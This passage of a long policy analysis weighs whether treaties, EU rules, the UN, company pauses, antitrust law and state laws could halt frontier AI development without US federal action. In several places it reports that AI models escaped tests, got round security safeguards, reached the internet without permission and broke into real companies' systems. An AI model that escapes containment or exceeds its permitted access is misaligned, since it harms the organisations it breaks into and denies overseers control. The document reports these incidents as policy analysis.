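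Kyoto also shows that when the largest member leaves a treaty, the others can gain bargaining power or leave too. The protocol could take effect only with countries that produced 55 percent of the rich world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, which had produced 36 percent, it needed Russia, which had produced 17 percent. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Canada withdrew at the end of 2012. India could bargain as Russia did over the middle-power treaty that Conjecture and ControlAI propose, because its population is so hard to replace.

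The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the best example for those who hope a treaty can work without American ratification. Negotiators finished the text in 1996. India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. President Clinton was the first to sign, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Eight of them, including the United States and China, never have, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

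Even so, the United States had gone 33 years without a nuclear explosion when Trump called for new tests in October 2025. His energy secretary then said that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, four years before the treaty opened for signature. The treaty added a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six North Korean tests. It also gave reason to expect that other countries would resume testing if the United States did.

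### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The United States helped write the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals and pressed other governments to accept it. In the late 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. It also estimated that they would prevent harm, mainly from skin cancer, worth about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and about $3.6 trillion if other countries acted too. By contrast, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits.

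The protocol's ban on buying these chemicals from non-parties was therefore never needed to bring in the United States. It persuaded smaller countries to join, and it was more effective because it covered the American market. Every country has since joined.

The treaties suggest which features matter most when Washington decides whether to restrain itself.

| Feature | Where it helped | Would a halt have it? |
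|---|---|---|
| The United States gains even if it acts alone | Montreal | No, as long as China keeps racing |
| A substitute exists at a tolerable cost | Montreal, and partly mines | No |
| The ban preserves an American lead | Test ban | Yes, but only if it also binds China |
| Outsiders can detect a violation | Test ban | Yes for large sites, less so for small ones |
| Members can penalise non-parties | Montreal | Yes, but the United States would be the target |

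The nuclear test ban is the closest parallel to an AI halt. The United States had carried out about half of all nuclear tests, so a ban on further tests left it with the most data and the best computer models. A halt that bound China would similarly preserve the American lead in AI. But if China accepted a halt and the United States did not, the United States would already benefit from China's restraint and have little reason to join unless it saw a high risk of losing control of AI.

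A halt also differs from the test ban because it would deprive AI companies of new models, which they need. The American military had little need of new warhead designs for decades, and American weapons laboratories could maintain the existing warheads without testing them.

A treaty without the United States would also have trouble keeping its members. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country may sometimes leave an agreement because of a fundamental change that its parties did not foresee. Finke thinks a likely example is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. If the United States stayed out, it would already be ahead when the treaty began, so members could hardly call its lead unforeseen. They would need an explicit right to withdraw, and would probably use it as the American lead grew.

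### What the EU AI Act requires

In treaties, governments mostly agree to restrain themselves. A market-access rule applies directly to companies, so an American developer may have to follow it even if the US government objects. The most important example for AI is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market.

All such developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Those with the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold at which the House version of the Sanders bill would impose a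 pause. The Act requires a developer that passes this threshold to test the model, secure it against theft and report serious incidents, but still allows it to train a model a hundred times larger.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply with the EU AI Act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it and Meta did not. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter contains the nearest thing to a halt in European rules, because signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable, though each company defines "acceptable" for itself.

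Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company the maximum fine is about 11 days' revenue, which may be less than the company would lose by delaying a new model. The office can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it, which is a stronger threat than the fine.

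The EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also sent questions to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can then evaluate the models.

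#### Whether the Act covers training

A halt has to stop a model before it exists, and it is doubtful whether the AI Act can do that. The Commission maintains that a developer's duties run from the start of the main pre-training run until the model's retirement. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the law, argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

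Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, which happened while both companies' models were in testing. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on the Euronews report without having verified it, says that the two companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research.

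Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Even on the Commission's broader reading, the law applies only where there is some connection with Europe. An American laboratory could train a model, use it only for its own research in California and never offer it to a European. If the fear is that such a model would help to build superintelligence, this internal research would be its most dangerous use, and European law covers it least.

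### Whether American developers have changed anything

The Act has made companies disclose more. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. Regnier credits the law with forcing companies to hand over information, though he declined to give details.

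Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessment and security practices in response. Their answers could become the first good evidence that European enforcement affects practices inside an American laboratory. So far there is no public evidence that any American developer cancelled, shrank or postponed a training run because of the Act.

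The evidence about releases is better, though it predates the Act's enforcement. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service four weeks later with an age check and new privacy options. In 2024 Meta withheld some Llama models that could process images from the EU and complained of unpredictable regulation. The rules did not prevent either company from training its models or selling them elsewhere.

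The AI Office also depends on American cooperation to see the models it regulates. Washington can keep an American model away from European inspectors, even though Europe can close its market to that model. In May 2026 OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without receiving a similar offer, and only the British government's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The American export order in June then prolonged the wait, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

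### The dispute over the Brussels effect

Some foreign companies follow European rules everywhere because running two versions of a product would cost more. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect, and the standard example is the EU's 2018 data protection law. Anton Leicht accepts that such a rule can in practice govern how companies develop AI, if they cannot afford to leave the European market or build a separate product for it. But he argues that this influence is fading.

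Leicht's explanation is that a rule of this kind works best the first time, when mid-level officials can settle the details before politicians notice. Companies then build their procedures around the rule, which makes it hard to remove. Foreign opposition comes sooner with each new law. AI is now a prominent issue in both Washington and Europe, so a developer that finds a European duty too burdensome can ask the American administration to intervene. Leicht thinks the parts of the Act on general-purpose models are better than the rest, but he does not expect the EU to enforce them once they become a burden. He also does not expect a Democratic administration to welcome European regulation of American AI companies.

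The EU tried to regulate foreign airlines' emissions but retreated after the United States objected. From 2012 European law required airlines to hold emission permits for whole flights to and from Europe, including the part over the Atlantic. The EU's highest court upheld the rule. Congress responded with a law that let the transportation secretary forbid American airlines to comply, and Obama, a Democrat who wanted action on climate change, signed it. By then the EU had already suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents. China and India also opposed the rule, so the retreat was not due to the United States alone.

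The EU has not always backed down, however. In July 2026 the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under its competition rules for digital markets. Trump accused Europe of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. The EU's powers over general-purpose AI still took effect on schedule a few days later, and the AI Office was hiring 38 more people, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But Leicht's prediction concerns enforcement that burdens a developer much more than a request for documents does, and the Commission has not yet tried that under the AI Act.

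#### The best reply, and its limits

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides. The best reply to Leicht comes from a 2025 paper by Iradukunda. It argues that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself, not to the service around it. A separate model for each market would be expensive, so the Code should become the worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it. This could happen without a new dispute between governments.

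Christoph argues that developers can divide compliance by market. Data protection rules forced companies to rebuild their systems, and it then made no sense to run a weaker version alongside for other markets. With AI, a developer can sell the same model everywhere, giving European customers the full documentation and others the minimum. Producing two sets of documents costs little more because the expensive part, the model, is already finished. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where Europe might require changes to the model itself if it specifies them early enough.

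Both could be right about different duties. Companies can complete paperwork for one market only, but a safeguard trained into a model is hard to remove for a single market. A limit on the size of training runs would be easy to follow in one market only, because developers already sell models in several sizes. If the EU banned models trained with more than 10^26 operations, an American company could offer Europeans a smaller model and train a larger one for everyone else.

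To prevent this, the EU would have to exclude any company that trained a model above the limit anywhere in the world, regardless of what it sold in Europe. If AI sales followed GDP, the EU would account for about 22 percent of the market outside China. A company shut out of the EU would then need to raise its revenue elsewhere by about 28 percent to make up for the loss, so it would comply only if it expected the larger model to raise that revenue by less. Frontier developers expect much more from a new generation of models. Such a rule would also in effect be a trade sanction, and would bring the retaliation that weakens the middle-power coalition.

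More countries could increase the pressure by adopting the same rule. Franklin (2026), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that middle powers impose mandatory rules on every laboratory operating in their territory, regardless of what Washington or Beijing wants. They are a long way from doing so. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of them legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Most of the prohibitions concerned what people do with AI, so authorities could act only after somebody had misused it.

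The most likely effect of market rules is therefore better testing, security and reporting at companies that continue training. A later halt would need some of that information. A November open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, calls for Europe to be able to check developers' claims about how much compute they use, which would be directly useful to inspectors.

### What the United Nations can decide

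Middle powers that wanted to turn such rules into a treaty would probably start at the United Nations. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", uses and behaviours of AI that would be forbidden everywhere. They launched the call during the General Assembly's annual meeting, but no UN body has adopted the petition. With weeks left before that deadline, governments have not reached an agreement.

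Leicht dismisses the call because most powerful decision-makers on AI have never heard of it, and because the UN cannot impose anything that a major power opposes. He reports that its supporters think red lines would give governments a proposal to turn to once AI became politically important. This was partly tested in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies and the subject reached the Security Council. The governments there did not take up the red lines.

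The UN General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members, writes an annual report on the evidence but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others, planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Each meeting ends with a summary by the co-chairs. The United States has no veto over either body. In February 2026 it voted against the panel's proposed members and lost by 117 to 2.

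| Body | What it can decide | Is there an American veto? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The content of its own reports | No |
| Global Dialogue | Nothing binding | No |
| General Assembly | Recommendations, and whether to open treaty negotiations | No |
| Security Council | Measures that bind every member state | Yes |

A majority in the UN General Assembly could open negotiations on an AI treaty over American objections, as it did for nuclear weapons, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined. The Security Council is the only UN body that could order all countries to halt. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, and no parliament had to ratify the order. A similar resolution could limit training runs everywhere, but it would need nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia,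 Britain or France. The United States would therefore have to vote for it or abstain.

The Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026 at France's invitation. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Dario Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, called the dangers "real and imminent". France wanted an international framework, and China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation.

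The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that the American representative, Michael Kratsios, told the Council to share good practice and not to establish "a global regulatory scheme". He also argued that rapid progress was no reason to stop development or restrict it through new global structures. The meeting produced no agreement and no common limit on the pace of AI, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* notes that the Council had also met on AI in 2023 and 2024. Nobody proposed a resolution in September, so no member had to use a veto.

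### Rules for a later president to join

European leaders renewed their push for a global AI pact after the midterms, hoping that a weaker Trump would make agreement more likely, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, sees an opening for talks with the new Congress but expects them to take time. Franklin suggests that a president who takes office in 2029 wanting to repair relations with allies might find it easier to join safety rules if the other major powers had already agreed on them.

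Something similar happened with the ozone layer. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention that contained no limits. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the negotiators, who already had a forum and a schedule, agreed on binding cuts by September 1987. But the United States had been part of that process from the start. The mine ban treaty has been open to new members since 1997, and three Democratic presidents who sympathised with its aims left office without joining it.

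## Restraint by AI companies, US states and local authorities

Foreign rules are hard to apply to a training run in the United States, but the company running it can stop it at any time. The state where the company operates can also make the run slower or more expensive. Premise 4 is that none of them can bring about a halt without federal action.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments to govern the pace of development together with the industry. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span that day.

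Later that month OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). After the Hugging Face break-in, the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

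Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay its next model, though not in response to an incident. The company is using the time to move dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. It now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic says it will wait longer if security is not good enough by January.

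Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. It had released two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier the same month, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Amodei describes all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Some employees want their companies to go further. Staff have called for restraint in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios reported in November that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. Some want to stop training new ones altogether, according to a later Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026). Employees can have a lot of power over an AI company. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly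 770 staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, which it did within days. A similar threat could stop a training run at one company, but competitors would carry on and could hire anyone willing to continue.

### Speed limits and capability limits

Anthropic has adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the period. Companies could still use the new model for safety work during the wait. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

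A wait before researchers may use a new model slows development more when models take less time to build. If a model takes g days to build, and researchers cannot make progress on the next one until they may use the latest, a wait of w days slows development to g/(g + w) of its former pace.

| Days to build a model | Pace with a 14-day wait | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 93% | 75% | 67% |
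| 30 | 68% | 33% | 25% |

The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could still use the previous model. But the rule becomes more restrictive as AI speeds up research. With a 90-day wait, a company could use at most about four successive models a year, each to help build the next, however fast its research became. With a 14-day wait, it could use up to 26.

A speed limit only slows development, but another part of Amodei's proposal could halt it. He wants regulators to be able to block the training, release or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. An agency would set capability thresholds that developers could not pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers these thresholds to a cap on computing power but does not suggest where to set them, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes. If the agency set a low threshold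 and a demanding safety standard, frontier development would stop until a developer met the standard.

Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of restraint, thinks that companies should not be left to restrain themselves, because a single company that refused could endanger the public. He therefore comes close to accepting premise 4.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after his. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want the leading developers to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and it asks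 other developers to make the same commitment, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

To measure capability, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th piece of a text before seeing it, and the text has N pieces, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

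A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the idea on 22 November, but he admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal does not say what the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

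### How critics and rivals responded

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a large company's use of regulation to keep out competitors. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while firms that make many small custom models cannot. He also claims that Anthropic's lobbyists want the rules to apply to models that take at least 10^25 operations. The largest models take about 10^27, according to an opinion article in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, so a threshold a hundred times lower would also cover start-ups that adapt a freely available model.

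Amodei says the law should apply only to frontier companies. If Sacks is right about the lobbying, the threshold is too low for that aim, and Congress could raise it. But small models that anyone can download and alter may then have few safeguards.

Other critics think that Anthropic is doing too little. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes most of the proposals but doubts that they can be enforced, because a company could write a risk report that met the rules and revealed little. He adds that Anthropic must stay near the front to lead by example, which encourages its rivals to go faster. Amodei concedes this tension. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would recognise that point.

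Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Both men were asking for rules, which is easier than delaying their own models. Elon Musk had backed the direction of the September essay, but a sceptic quoted in Scientific American earlier in the year had said that Musk "would never slow down".

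### What happens when one company waits

Suppose three companies are about to release equally good models. Company A is ready now, B will be ready in four weeks and C in ten. A company with the best model on the market makes an extra $500 million a week in profit until a rival matches it.

| Who delays by six weeks | A ready | B ready | C ready | Delay to the frontier | Profit from leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
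| Nobody | Now | Week 4 | Week 10 | None | A earns $2 billion |
| A alone | Week 6 | Week 4 | Week 10 | 4 weeks | B earns $1 billion |
| All three | Week 6 | Week 10 | Week 16 | 6 weeks | A earns $2 billion |

If A delays alone, it gives up $2 billion and delays the frontier by only four weeks, because B gets there first. If all three delay, A keeps its lead and the frontier is delayed by the full six weeks. OpenAI argues for common standards for the same reason. Its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and a laboratory that stops alone cannot tell whether others are also stopping.

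An agreement among the three would still be fragile. B could break it and earn $1 billion by releasing its model two weeks before A. C would gain nothing by cheating, since it would not be ready until week 10. But if the companies agreed on 12 weeks instead of six, B could earn $4 billion by cheating and leading for eight weeks, and C could lead for two. A longer delay gives more companies a reason to cheat and increases what each can earn by it. A six-week delay is therefore poor evidence that companies could keep up a halt for years.

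Amodei believes that competition can also spread good behaviour. When engineers choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, although thezvi reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access that an employee has. Competition for engineers may spread practices that hurt a company less than losing good engineers would. A long halt would hurt it much more, and Anthropic also has to answer to shareholders now, having raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November. As a public benefit corporation, it is allowed to put its mission ahead of profit, but it is not obliged to halt development.

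Scientists have kept a voluntary pause before. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied until the following February, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions. Most of the researchers worked at universities, depended on public grants and had little money at stake. The pause also lasted only about seven months, after which the government's main funder of medical research issued rules for the work it paid for.

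### What competitors may agree to

A pact among developers could also violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit output. Executives can go to prison for the clearest violations, and customers or rivals can sue for three times their losses.

Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In the 1970s a society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because a group of competitors may not decide for itself that competition is bad for the public. In a case even closer to an AI pause, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers in 1969 of agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. Although that agreement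 harmed the public and a pause in AI might protect it, both restrict the development of a better product.

Any company may still stop development on its own, even if it expects others to follow. Companies can generally share safety research, warn each other about attacks and develop common tests, as long as these are not a cover for dividing the market. They may also lobby together for a law that would restrict them all. The legal risk begins when one company promises to stop if another does and the other accepts. OpenAI's capability limits and David Krueger's plan for a conditional pause among company leaders would both require something like this agreement.

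The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue over an agreement to halt development, but this does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Congress could exempt such an agreement from antitrust law. In either case, the companies would be relying on the federal government to at least tolerate their agreement.

A state could offer another way round the Sherman Act. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted the sale of raisins to keep prices up, although growers sent more than 90 percent of the crop out of the state. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to a restriction the state had imposed. Later rulings require a clear state policy and active supervision by officials. In principle, California could therefore limit AI training and supervise companies' compliance. No state has tried this with AI,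 and Congress could overrule it.

### What the state laws require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model before releasing it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

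Under California's SB 53, a company writes its own plan and can be fined for breaking it. A company that promised to stop training at some level of danger could therefore owe a fine if it continued. But the maximum is $1 million per violation, and the company can revise its plan if it publishes and explains the change. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a separate document to satisfy the law while keeping its own safety policy. This suggests that the published plan may not be the one that guides decisions.

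New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, but none of the three states limits the size of a training run.

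California came closer to limiting development in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but that was a political decision, and a later governor could sign a stricter one.

### Data centres and the electricity grid

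States and towns have more direct control over land and electricity. Texas has paused grid approvals for data centres, so new sites there must wait for a connection, but existing sites keep their supply and can continue training. A developer that does not want to wait can generate its own power, as xAI did with mobile gas turbines at its first Colossus data centre in Memphis.

By a rough calculation, one state's pause would delay the industry by only weeks. The calculation assumes that the American stock of AI chips would otherwise grow 3.3-fold in a year, that a fifth of the new chips were going to Texas, and that Texas pauses for that year. If none of the projects move to other states, the stock grows 2.84-fold and ends the year about six and a half weeks behind. If half of them move, the delay is about three weeks.

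Ballot measures on data centres, such as those of November 2026, let voters refuse a site or make it more expensive only within their own city, county or state. Most people who oppose data centres worry about electricity bills, water and noise, so a developer may satisfy them by paying for a power line or building elsewhere. A developer needs only one state that will let it build, so a halt that relied on the states would need all of them to refuse.

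| Measure | Main effect | Stops training at existing sites? | Can a project avoid it by moving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York frontier laws | Disclosure and incident reports | No | Not easily, while the company does business there |
| Texas pause on grid approvals | Delays new sites | No | Yes, or by generating its own power |
| Local ballot measures and zoning | Block particular sites or raise their cost | No | Yes |

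If nearly every state refused new data centre sites, developers would have to rely on the capacity they already had, much as they would under a chip embargo. The federal government could weaken this refusal by offering federal land, where local zoning has much less force. The Energy Department selected four of its own sites for AI data centres in 2025.

A state might do better to regulate the companies' offices or sales. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, and a ban on directing large training runs from the state would force them to stop or to move many of their researchers. Some would refuse to go, which might delay the next model by months. But Musk has already moved the headquarters of Tesla and SpaceX from California to Texas, so a company's threat to leave would be believable. A ban on selling models from such training runs in the state would be harder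 to escape. California produces about 14 percent of American GDP, so if sales followed GDP, a company that gave up the state would need about 16 percent more revenue from the rest of the country to make up the loss. But a company could still train a model and use it only internally, as it could under European market rules.

### Whether Washington could override the states

Congress can override state law on almost any part of AI development, because training and selling models involve commerce between states. It has so far been reluctant to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has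 to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

From January, Democrats can block a bill that only overrides state AI laws, but they might accept an override in exchange for a federal safety law. Amodei opposes this trade. He wants federal rules to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. If Congress adopted his approach, a state could still impose a halt on the companies within its jurisdiction.

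California's restrictions on nuclear power suggest how a state halt on AI development might survive in court. In 1976 the state stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Federal law let only the federal government regulate nuclear safety, but in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium because the state had justified it on economic grounds. The moratorium is still in force, but Congress left it alone, and electricity companies went on building reactors in other states. A state halt on AI would similarly last only as long as the federal government tolerated it, and a president who wants to win the AI race has a stronger reason to intervene than anyone had in the nuclear case.

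A private lawsuit would not need the agreement of the president or Congress. Plaintiffs have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop them from developing AI, according to a headline in Actualno. A judge can order a company to stop an activity, but the plaintiffs must first show that it threatens them with real and fairly immediate harm. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a physics experiment near Geneva, because they feared it might destroy the Earth. The court dismissed the case, and an appeals court agreed in 2010 that they had not shown a credible threat. People suing AI companies have better evidence, because models have already broken into the systems of real organisations. But those break-ins would more readily justify compensation or an order to improve security than an order to stop frontier development.
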